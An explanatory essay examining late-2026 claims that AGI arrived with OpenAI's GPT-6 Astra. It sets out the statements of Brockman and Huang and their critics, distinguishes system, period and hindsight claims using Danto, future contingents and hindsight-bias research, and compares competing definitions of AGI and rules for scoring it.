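# How claims that AGI has begun can be evaluated

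## What people claim when they say that AGI has begun

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence with the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. People disagree about its exact definition, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and whose stated goal is AGI, has used more than one. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. The company's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people may look back on the release as the arrival of AGI. Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Several researchers disagreed. Some thought Astra fell short, and others thought the term was too vague for anyone to tell whether AGI had arrived.

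A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* notes that this task requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, which helps explain why such models can do things that nobody directly trained them to do. An AI agent is a model that works toward a goal over many steps, opening programs, reading the results and choosing its next action without a person prompting each one. Brockman put the most emphasis on one such skill, "computer use", in which Astra operates ordinary software much as a person would. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The most prominent benchmark in the launch was ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on it, depending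 on the software around the model, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a write-up by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

### Brockman's statements

Brockman ended the briefing of 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The weakest of his earlier claims in the briefing was that it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". This could be true even if the era had not begun, because it is a claim about what a sensible person may believe. He added that people could reasonably call Astra the first AGI, and that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he once expected, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*.

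Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) gives the longest version of Brockman's remark about the future. He imagined people a couple of years from now asking when AGI really came about, and thought the answer would be "about this time" and "might be about this model".

Axios reported that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, though he left it to users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." OpenAI did not make the same claim officially. When reporters asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did in an agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*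 quotes that exchange from the technology site The New Stack. OpenAI's official account did not use the term in its launch posts, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

Brockman had put it differently again before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and recalled that OpenAI had at first expected a moment that everyone would agree on. He said that "in some ways" the AGI era had already begun, and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". Taken literally, these remarks commit him to the AGI era having begun, but not to any particular system being AGI. They also change the test from what a model can do to what most people would accept as AGI, which a survey could measure but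 a benchmark could not.

News reports favoured the strongest reading. The Next Web titled its launch-day story *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), relying on a Washington Post report that he had told journalists Astra qualifies. In November, at a conference held by the news company Semafor, an interviewer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether OpenAI had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better successors to themselves. Altman replied that it is hard to draw a clear line, just as one cannot say that there was no AGI before and now suddenly there is. A clip of his answer circulated as an announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 explained in *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026). In early December he said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the most intelligent thing known to humanity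 in the universe, according to a paraphrase in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). This claim is bolder, but it avoids the question of where AGI begins.

### Huang's declaration and the replies

On 6 September, Huang posted without qualification that "AGI has arrived." He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's data centre there. Nvidia supplied the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra and, as The Next Web pointed out, had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

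Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI hype, responded within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him calling the post an attempted takeover of a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang clearly does, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't settle whether his claim is true. The lack of a definition is a more serious problem, because without one nobody can check the claim. Marcus was objecting to the post rather than the model. His first assessment of Astra, quoted by the forum user gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, was that it looked "pretty impressive" and that multiple reports suggested "a genuine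 advance".

Other specialists objected too, though their reasons do not all support the same conclusion. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, thinks the claim is false. He told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and that he confidently expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. His prediction is plausible, but such failures rule out AGI only if the definition allows no gaps in ability.

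Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, reached the same verdict by a stated standard, the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. He told Roytburg that the models are astounding, but that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He also spent three hours supervising GPT-5.6 as it moved his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify, but this trial is weak evidence about Astra because GPT-5.6 is an earlier model.

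ARC Prize took no position on whether Astra is AGI. The foundation described it as "meaningful progress towards generalization" and said it was not claiming AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation and governance of AI at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition or measure is stable enough to judge Astra against, and that she therefore does not believe it has achieved AGI. Her argument can support withholding belief, but not concluding that Astra falls short, since that would also require a stable definition. Altman had recently taken a similar view of the term, calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" in a podcast.

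Forrester, a research and advisory firm, agreed with Huang's conclusion but found his post closer to marketing than to measurement. It holds that AGI has arrived at a barely competent level, and that the independent critics keep raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Some of the disagreement over Astra is about what AGI means. Two people can agree on what the model does and still disagree on whether the term covers the least capable general system or only one that outperforms experts.

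### Earlier declarations

People had attached the label to earlier systems well before September 2026, on other grounds and with other dates:

- 2023: Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University published an essay announcing that AGI had arrived. Their ground was that the language models of the time could do things for which they had no direct training. Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. He told Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general.
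- January 2026: Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, put the "AGI moment" in 2020. In that year OpenAI researchers published a paper showing that their model GPT-3 did better on a wide range of language tasks than models built for those tasks. Sloan, a novelist and programmer, expected the industry to resist the declaration, since it would give up "the luxury of an ever-receding goal". Eight months later Brockman did declare an AGI era, with a starting date some six years after Sloan's.
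- March 2026: Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman "We've achieved AGI", the remark that gave Kahn (2026) the title of *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* His criterion was the ability to create a company worth a billion dollars. In September he declared AGI again and did not mention the criterion. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could meet it in theory, but that this remains hypothetical until one person with a model, or an agent alone, builds such a business.

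An essay in *Nature* also claimed that AGI had arrived. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that people who make such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world.

Some people who did much to establish AGI as a research field dispute the 2023 claim. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet and would learn from far less text than a person reads. Agüera y Arcas's notion of generality requires neither creativity nor the ability to learn from so little text, so his evidence about the breadth of language models does not answer these objections, and the objections would not persuade him.

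Sloan's argument has a different weakness. He imagines a visitor showing the models of 2026 to the researchers who wrote the GPT-3 paper, just after its publication, and he is sure that they would call those models AGI. Even if he is right, their reaction would be evidence about the models of 2026 and would give no reason to place the threshold at GPT-3.

### Three claims in one sentence

People who say "AGI has begun" can be making at least three different claims. One is the *system claim*, that a particular AI system is AGI. Huang's post makes this claim about Astra, and whether it is true depends on what AGI means and what Astra can do.

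The *period claim* is that the period in which AGI exists or comes into being has started, as in "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, defends such a claim by comparing AGI to the smartphone. The first smartphone did not need every feature of today's phones to open the smartphone era. He calls Astra "proto-AGI", so he can grant that an era may have begun while denying that anyone has shown that AGI exists. The comparison is imperfect because the first smartphone was already a smartphone, while a proto-AGI is not yet AGI. He therefore has to use the looser sense of the period claim, in which it is enough that AGI has started to come into being.

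The *hindsight claim* is that people in the future will identify the present as the start of AGI. Brockman made this claim when he imagined people looking back from a couple of years ahead. Siegler doubts it because there may never be a single moment when everything changed with AI. The claim is about how people will judge the present later, and a memorable launch or a change in the meaning of "AGI" may influence that judgement as easily as a model's abilities.

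Because the three claims have different subjects, the same course of events can make one true and another false. The cases below are invented:

| Course of events | System claim about Astra | Period claim | Hindsight claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 was already AGI in 2020, Astra is AGI too, and historians settle on 2020 | True | True | False |
| Astra falls just short, its successor qualifies within a year, and later writers date AGI to the Astra launch | False | True | True |
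| Astra belongs to a long run of improvements that ends in AGI in 2035, and historians choose 2035 | False | True, if the period includes AGI's coming into being | False |
| Work on present methods stalls and AGI is a century away, but the public comes to use "AGI" for the systems of 2026 | False | False | True |

Two of the claims are linked. If Astra is AGI, then AGI exists, and the period claim follows in the sense given above. Someone who reserves the word "era" for a time when AGI has spread through ordinary life could still reject the period claim, since OpenAI gave Astra only to a limited set of organisations on launch day. Neither claim is linked in this way to the claim about hindsight. Huang could be right about Astra and Brockman still wrong about what people will say, if people come to agree with Sloan that the threshold had already been crossed by 2020.

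## Whether a statement about future hindsight can be tested

The hindsight claim describes a present event by its relation to events that have not happened yet. In the 1960s the philosopher Arthur Danto studied how historians describe past events this way. He used the term *narrative sentence* for a sentence that describes an event by reference to a later one, such as "The Thirty Years War began in 1618." In May of that year Protestant nobles threw two Catholic governors out of a window of Prague Castle, and anyone in the city could see that a revolt was under way. But nobody could know that a thirty years' war had begun, because nobody could know that the fighting would last until 1648.

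Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler, who knows everything that happens as it happens and immediately writes it all down. The Chronicler's entry for 1618 would include the governors being thrown from a window in Prague, but not the start of the Thirty Years War. More information about 1618 would not help, because the Chronicler lacks information about the next thirty years. Newton's birth would likewise appear as just another birth.

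"AGI began with Astra" is a narrative sentence if it means that AGI later grew out of Astra. An Ideal Chronicler in September 2026 could not write it, even knowing every task that Astra could do. The Chronicler could write "Astra is AGI", if it is true and the term has a definite meaning, because that claim does not depend on later events. Brockman's remark that people may look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI is a forecast that they will one day assert a narrative sentence. Danto's argument allows such forecasts. For example, someone in 1618 could have correctly guessed that a thirty-year war had started.

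*What did Danto show?*, a 2026 philosophy paper, distinguishes two reasons why people may be unable to describe an event properly at the time. The first is that the future is still open. When a group of animals splits off from its population, nobody can tell whether a new species has started, because that depends on what happens over many generations. The second is that people lack a concept. In 1831, Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley and overlooked the scored rocks and perched boulders that a glacier had left around them.

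Both reasons could apply to AGI. What will descend from Astra is not yet settled, so no test of Astra can reveal it. Astra may also have, or lack, some property essential to general intelligence that nobody yet has a concept for. That fact would already exist, like the marks of the glacier, and better theory could reveal it. This is a reason to keep testing present systems, since, as the paper points out, new concepts usually come from current investigations.

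### Four parts of the claim

Taken literally, the hindsight claim only predicts what people will say. Brockman presumably meant that they would be right, since he imagined them asking when AGI "really" was created. For them to be right, three things must be true besides the verdict itself.

| Part | In the case of Astra | When people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | The systems of September 2026 have certain abilities, such as operating ordinary software | Now |
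| Later state | AGI exists at a later date, by a stated definition | At that date |
| Link | The later AGI depends causally on Astra, or works by the same methods | Partly now, mostly later |
| Verdict | People at the later date say that AGI began around September 2026 | At that date, from surveys and histories |

The later state can be a social change rather than a machine. For Bauschard, an era begins when a new capability "starts reorganizing institutions, markets, expectations, and power", and he concedes that this is harder to falsify than a claim about a system. It becomes easier to falsify if someone states how much reorganisation to expect and by when. Without a date, no observation could refute the prediction of a later state, because an AGI that has not arrived by 2040 might still arrive in 2041.

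Some evidence about the causal link already exists. Axios reported that, according to OpenAI, Astra was the company's first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. If Astra in turn helps to train its successors, that would be a causal link of the required kind. But if helping to produce a more capable successor is enough to make a model the start of AGI, the models that helped supervise Astra's training would qualify before Astra. Someone who dates the start to Astra therefore needs a further reason, most obviously an ability that earlier models lacked.

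### Whether the forecast is already true or false

If people in 2028 do date AGI to September 2026, was Brockman's forecast already true when he made it? Aristotle raised the general problem with the sentence "There will be a sea battle tomorrow." He reasoned that if the sentence is true today, the battle is already inevitable, and if it is false, the battle is impossible. Since the battle may or may not happen, he concluded that the sentence is not yet true or false, although it is certain that there either will or will not be a battle.

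The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* describes the main modern positions on whether a forecast about an undecided event can already be true or false. Jan Łukasiewicz gave such forecasts a third value, "indeterminate", but in his logic "either there will be a sea battle or there will not" is also indeterminate, which is hard to believe. Supervaluationists such as Thomason avoid this result by counting a forecast as true only if it is true in every possible future, as the either-or sentence is. Nuel Belnap and his co-authors allow truth only relative to one possible course of history. John MacFarlane thinks a forecast's truth depends on when it is assessed, so the same forecast is neither true nor false when assessed on the eve of the battle but true when assessed during it. Followers of the medieval philosopher William of Ockham call a forecast true if events will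 in fact go that way, even though they could go otherwise. A few philosophers hold that all such forecasts are false, because they think a forecast presents the future as inevitable.

The encyclopedia tests these views with the example of a horse race. Rob tells Bob in the middle of the race that Bob's horse will win, the horse does win, and Bob exclaims, "You were right! It was true!" That is a natural thing to say, and Ockham's followers can agree with Bob, whereas supervaluationists have to reply that Rob's remark was neither true nor false when he made it. All of them can agree about which horse won. Likewise, in 2028 they could consult the same surveys and histories and disagree only about whether Brockman's forecast was already true when he made it. Danto thought that claims about an unsettled future have no truth value, but people bet on horses without resolving that question, and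 they can also assign a probability to Brockman's forecast without resolving it.

### Cases that separate the parts

Progress might stall in 2027, leaving the best systems of 2040 little better than Astra. The stall would not matter if Astra already met the chosen definition of AGI. If Astra fell short, however, AGI would still not exist in 2040, and it would be wrong to say that it began with Astra. Brockman spoke of looking back after a couple of years, so the time to judge his forecast is around September 2028. A stall would then be recent enough for many people to think it temporary, and they might still give the verdict he predicted.

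AGI might also arrive through a different kind of system, say in 2035, using a method not derived from large language models. A causal link could remain if models descended from Astra had helped to design the new system or written its code. But nearly everything in the computing industry of 2026, including the power stations that supply it, will have contributed in some way to the AI of 2035. A useful test therefore needs a stricter condition, for instance that AGI would have come years later without Astra and models like it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, so the link may remain in dispute even when everyone agrees that AGI exists. Biologists would at least require descent. If one splinter group dies out and another later gives rise to a new species, the species did not begin with the group that died out.

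A change in the meaning of "AGI" is harder to deal with. By 2028 people might apply the term to any program that can operate a computer, and then truthfully say, in their sense of the word, that AGI began in 2026. This would fulfil the literal forecast without showing that anything happened which the speakers of 2026 would have called AGI. One safeguard is to ask the later judges to apply a definition from 2026. But a new concept can also come from new knowledge. *What did Danto show?* mentions old astronomical photographs that turned out to include images of a black hole, though nobody had the concept when the pictures were taken. Similarly, a later theory of intelligence might explain why some systems cope with new situations and others do not, and researchers could use it to test which kind Astra was, if OpenAI has kept it. It would be reasonable to defer to those researchers, but not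 to people who had merely grown used to a looser meaning of the word.

Finally, the judges may be wrong. They might credit Astra with work that its human supervisors did, or date AGI from its launch because they remember it well. The forecast about their verdict would then come true even though AGI had not begun in 2026. One could rule this out by defining the start of AGI as whenever future people say it began, but then the claim would no longer be about what machines can do. It would also be unclear which future people to ask, since people in 2050 may correct people in 2028. Danto thought no generation can give a final account of the past, because each is "temporally provincial with regard to the future".

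### Whether present disagreement is evidence

Many researchers deny that AGI has begun. A defender of the hindsight claim can reply that this is what one should expect even if it has. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Whether an event is the beginning of something depends on what follows it.
2. Nobody in 2026 can know what will follow Astra.
3. So nobody in 2026 can know whether AGI has begun.
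4. When nobody can know the answer to a question, people are as likely to disagree about it whichever answer is correct.
5. An observation that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false is no evidence against it.
6. So the present disagreement is no evidence that AGI has not begun.

Brockman has not set out this argument, but it fits his view that AGI is blurry and came in bits and pieces.

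The opening premise is true of narrative sentences but not of the system claim, so the argument can't be used to defend Huang's statement that AGI has arrived. The step about disagreement also fails in general, because some of people's reasons for disagreeing concern facts that anyone can check now. If Walsh is right that Astra fails at trivial things an eight-year-old can do, those failures count against the system claim whatever happens in 2030. The argument could equally be used to defend every earlier declaration of AGI, including those that put the start in 2020 or 2023. At most, it removes an objection, and only if there is a beginning for later people to see. Altman told a podcast that people at OpenAI talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they have reached AGI, as Information Age reported. If progress is such a ramp, hindsight will show how high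 it went but not a point where AGI began.

Critics can argue in the opposite direction:

1. An AGI can do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do.
2. If such a system existed, critics who looked for ordinary tasks that defeat it would find none.
3. Critics who kept looking and found none would eventually concede.
4. They have not conceded.
5. So AGI probably does not exist yet.

OpenAI once expected something similar, a moment that everyone would recognise. The weak point is the assumption that critics would concede. They might agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about the standard. Johnson, for example, asks which humans it has to be smarter than, at what, and with which tools. Walsh doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI, and without an agreed test there is no agreed point at which critics have to concede. Most critics also could not have searched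 Astra for failures in the week of the launch, because the first release was limited, so disagreement after years of open access would be much stronger evidence than disagreement after three days.

The two arguments assign different probabilities to the same observation, that experts still disagree about whether AGI has begun. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that someone starts with even odds that AGI has begun, and thinks disagreement 95 per cent likely if it has not. If AGI has barely crossed a disputed threshold, disagreement might still be 90 per cent likely, and observing it would lower the probability that AGI has begun only from 50 to about 49 per cent. If AGI is reliable across the board, disagreement might be only 30 per cent likely, and observing it would lower the probability to 24 per cent. Brockman describes a fuzzy arrival in pieces, so expert disagreement is weak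 evidence about his version, and the particular failures that experts find are stronger evidence.

### How far to trust the later judges

Knowing how things turned out changes people's view of how likely the outcome was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports three experiments on this with students in Israel. The students read passages of about 150 words on four unfamiliar events: a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two cases from psychotherapy. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. In the main experiment, one group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence that presented one outcome as true, and for three of those groups that sentence was false.

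English-speaking students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 per cent, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 per cent. In the other two experiments, new groups were asked to ignore the outcome but largely failed to do so.

| What the students had to do | Reported outcomes that got a higher probability than from students without the report | Average rise, in percentage points |
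|---|---|---|
| Judge how likely each outcome was | 24 of 24 | 10.8 |
| Answer as if they did not know the outcome | 13 of 16 | 9.2 |
| Guess the answers of other students who did not know it | 14 of 16 | 8.7 |

In the main experiment, telling people that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds they gave it, and the effect was largest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. Some of that increase might be reasonable, as Fischhoff allows, because people can learn something about a situation from its outcome. But such learning cannot justify the results of the other two tasks, in which the students had to reconstruct the view of someone who did not know the outcome.

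FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an atlas of replications, lists one successful later attempt to repeat the work and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations when people were asked to answer as if they did not know the outcome. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. None of these experiments asked people to date the start of anything, so they apply to AGI only by analogy.

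The judges of 2028 will need to know what happened after Astra, because no one can assess a narrative sentence without knowing what came later. But that knowledge may also bias their view of what the evidence showed in 2026. Fischhoff's students rated the importance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.78 among those told of a British victory and 4.11 among those told of a Gurkha victory. Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman thinks computer use could count as the start of the AGI era. Later judges may find it obvious that computer use was the decisive sign if AGI follows soon, or that Astra's remaining failures were the thing to watch if progress stalls. They should therefore be trusted more on what came after Astra than on how clear its importance was at the time.

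People cannot rely on memory to check their earlier judgements. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Anyone who wants to check in 2028 how well they judged Astra will need a note from 2026 that records a definition, a probability and their reasons.

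## Definitions of AGI and the verdicts they give

Several definitions of AGI are available in 2026, and the same model can qualify under one but not another. AGI Society points out that neither Brockman nor Huang chose a definition in September, and no test for AGI is generally accepted. The main definitions differ on whether AGI means doing paid work, performing at a certain level, having the full range of human abilities, or learning new skills efficiently.

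### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because the definition refers to "systems" in the plural, a collection of specialised systems could qualify together even if none of them were general.

"Most" in the Charter's definition could refer to tasks or to whole occupations. If AI outperformed people at 60 per cent of the tasks in every occupation, it would outperform them at most tasks but not at any whole occupation, because every job would still need a person for the other 40 per cent. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, adds that the Charter does not specify the quality of the work, the amount of supervision, the cost or the time allowed.

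The Charter does not exclude manual work, and Astra cannot nurse a patient or build a house. The best systems of late 2026 almost certainly do not meet the Charter's definition if it is applied to whole occupations, but whether they meet it for the tasks that people do at a computer is an open question. Figures on jobs and output are only indirect evidence, since firms may be slow to adopt a system that could already do the work. Aguilera Briones objects that market value is not a cognitive property, because a machine can replace a worker by being cheap without matching the worker's mind.

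### Depth and breadth as separate scales

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which rates a system's performance (depth) separately from its generality (breadth). The performance levels rise from emerging to competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman, and each can apply to a narrow or a general system. A general system is competent if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The framework rates autonomy on a separate scale, so a system that acts only when prompted can still rank high.

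The language models of 2023 qualified as "Emerging AGI", the first level. Aguilera Briones notes that Morris and colleagues thought the next level, "Competent AGI", matched most earlier ideas of AGI, and that no public system had reached it. The verdict on Astra therefore depends on which level counts as AGI. If the first level is enough, language models have been AGI for years. If AGI starts at the competent level, someone has to compare Astra with skilled adults across most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues described what a suitable set of tests would need but did not supply one. Astra is far above the median skilled adult in mathematics, where OpenAI reports a score of 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. "Competent" is a plausible overall rating for Astra, but nobody has made the comparison needed to confirm it.

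### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. The economist Basil Halperin used this standard when he judged that AGI had not arrived. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus.

"A Definition of AGI" makes its definition testable by using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of data on which test scores rise and fall together. The paper draws ten broad abilities from the theory and assigns 10 points to each. A system that scores all 100 points counts as AGI under this definition.

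| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
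| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a draft read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text or react to a signal quickly | 3 | 3 |
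| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The tasks specify what to test but don't fix the questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two graders who choose different tests can reach different totals.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues chose to leave out six of the sixteen broad abilities in the version of the theory they draw on. The six are physical or sensory and include smell and touch. The omission suits a definition of cognitive ability, but someone who thinks intelligence needs a body would reject it. Hendrycks and colleagues also concede that their examples are specific to English and that other weights would be reasonable. They deliberately leave out economic success, since the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent.

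By this definition, GPT-5 was clearly not AGI. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so Astra has no official score. GPT-5 lost points in eight of the ten abilities, and Astra would have to close all of those gaps to qualify. It therefore probably isn't AGI by this definition either, even if its total is much higher than GPT-5's 57.

Long-term memory is the hardest gap to judge. An AI agent can save notes and read them the next day, or keep a long record of its work in its context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They think the workarounds create an illusion of generality and fail on work that takes weeks. But people use notebooks too, so the objection is stronger where an agent's notes fail in practice than where they merely differ from human memory.

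### How the rule for combining scores changes the verdict

A total score lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. Suppose the bar for AGI is an average of 70 out of 100 across ten equally weighted abilities. A hypothetical system scores 100 for knowledge, for reading and writing, and for mathematics, 95 for reasoning, 90 for working memory and for speed, 85 for vision and for hearing, 80 for memory retrieval, and 5 for memory storage. Its average is 83, so it passes despite its very low score for memory storage. A second system that scores 75 for every ability also passes, but with a lower average.

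| Rule | Calculation | Uneven system | Even system | Is the uneven system AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the ten scores and divide by ten | 83 | 75 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root | 68 | 75 | No |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 5 | 75 | No |

The choice of rule reverses the verdict on the uneven system and changes which of the two systems ranks higher. The right rule depends on the work. The arithmetic mean gives a fair idea of how much a system can do if each task needs only one ability, but if a job needs all ten at once, the system's weakest ability may determine whether it can do the job. The choice matters less for people, because someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on the others.

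Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies several such rules to the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5. They all belong to one family, in which $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the scores and the number $p$ sets how far strengths may offset weaknesses:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

This is the arithmetic mean when $p = 1$, becomes the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as $p$ goes to negative infinity. GPT-5 scores 58 by the arithmetic mean, 16 by the geometric mean, and 0 by the harmonic mean ($p = -1$). The 58 differs from the 57 above because Fourati's figures add up to one point more.

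The score of 16 depends heavily on an arbitrary constant. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, and any product that includes a zero is zero, so its true geometric mean is 0. Fourati avoids this by replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks. A floor of one per cent would have given about 39. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 and gives GPT-5 a score of 24 per cent. In support, Fourati notes that this is close to the 18 per cent or so that GPT-5's best version scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles. That is weak support, because percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by chance.

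More usefully, Fourati calculates both means for a hypothetical successor that scores 30 for memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. The arithmetic mean rises only three points, to 61, while the geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55. Someone who uses the arithmetic mean could easily overlook the gain in memory storage, the improvement that matters most.

The rule for combining the ten scores does not affect the yes-or-no verdict of Hendrycks and colleagues. They set the bar at 100, and the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum each reach 100 only when every ability does. But full marks represent a highly proficient person, and many university graduates would fall short. Anyone who lowers the bar so that those graduates pass has to choose a rule. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of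 amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

In 2019 François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed, rather than as a level of performance. By this definition, a program that plays chess well after billions of practice games may be less intelligent than a child who plays passably after ten. The definition sets no threshold of efficiency for AGI, so evaluators have to choose one before they can use it to judge whether AGI has begun.

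ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Later the same year, even the lower of Astra's two scores was more than a hundred times higher. Whether Astra learns as efficiently as a person depends on when one starts counting its experience. It compares well with people if the count starts at the first move of an unfamiliar game, but by then it has already read vastly more in training than anyone could in a lifetime, which is Joscha Bach's complaint about such models. Chollet's definition includes prior knowledge, so the training cannot simply be left out, although people also start with abilities that took evolution a very long time to produce. The verdict under this definition is still open, but it is closer to yes than under the ten-ability definition.

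### Dropping the word

Some people think no definition of AGI can work. The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities. On this view, the question of whether AI has it can be answered "yes" in one sense, "no" in another, or "it's complicated".

Majumdar (2026) argues more formally in *The Relativity of AGI* that claims about AGI are undefined, and so neither true nor false, until someone specifies four things: the set of tasks, how often each task comes up, the measure of performance, and the resources the system may use. Calling a system "human-level" specifies none of these, since people differ widely and there is no agreed mix of tasks on which to compare them.

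Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can overturn a verdict. Suppose that AGI requires success on 99 per cent of tasks and a system succeeds on 99.05 per cent. Replacing one task in a thousand with one it fails could lower its score to 98.95 per cent, so it would no longer count as AGI. A system that scored 99.9 per cent would still qualify after that change. Replacing a few tasks can therefore change the verdict only for systems close to the threshold, but slightly rewording every task might change it even for a system that had scored well above the threshold.

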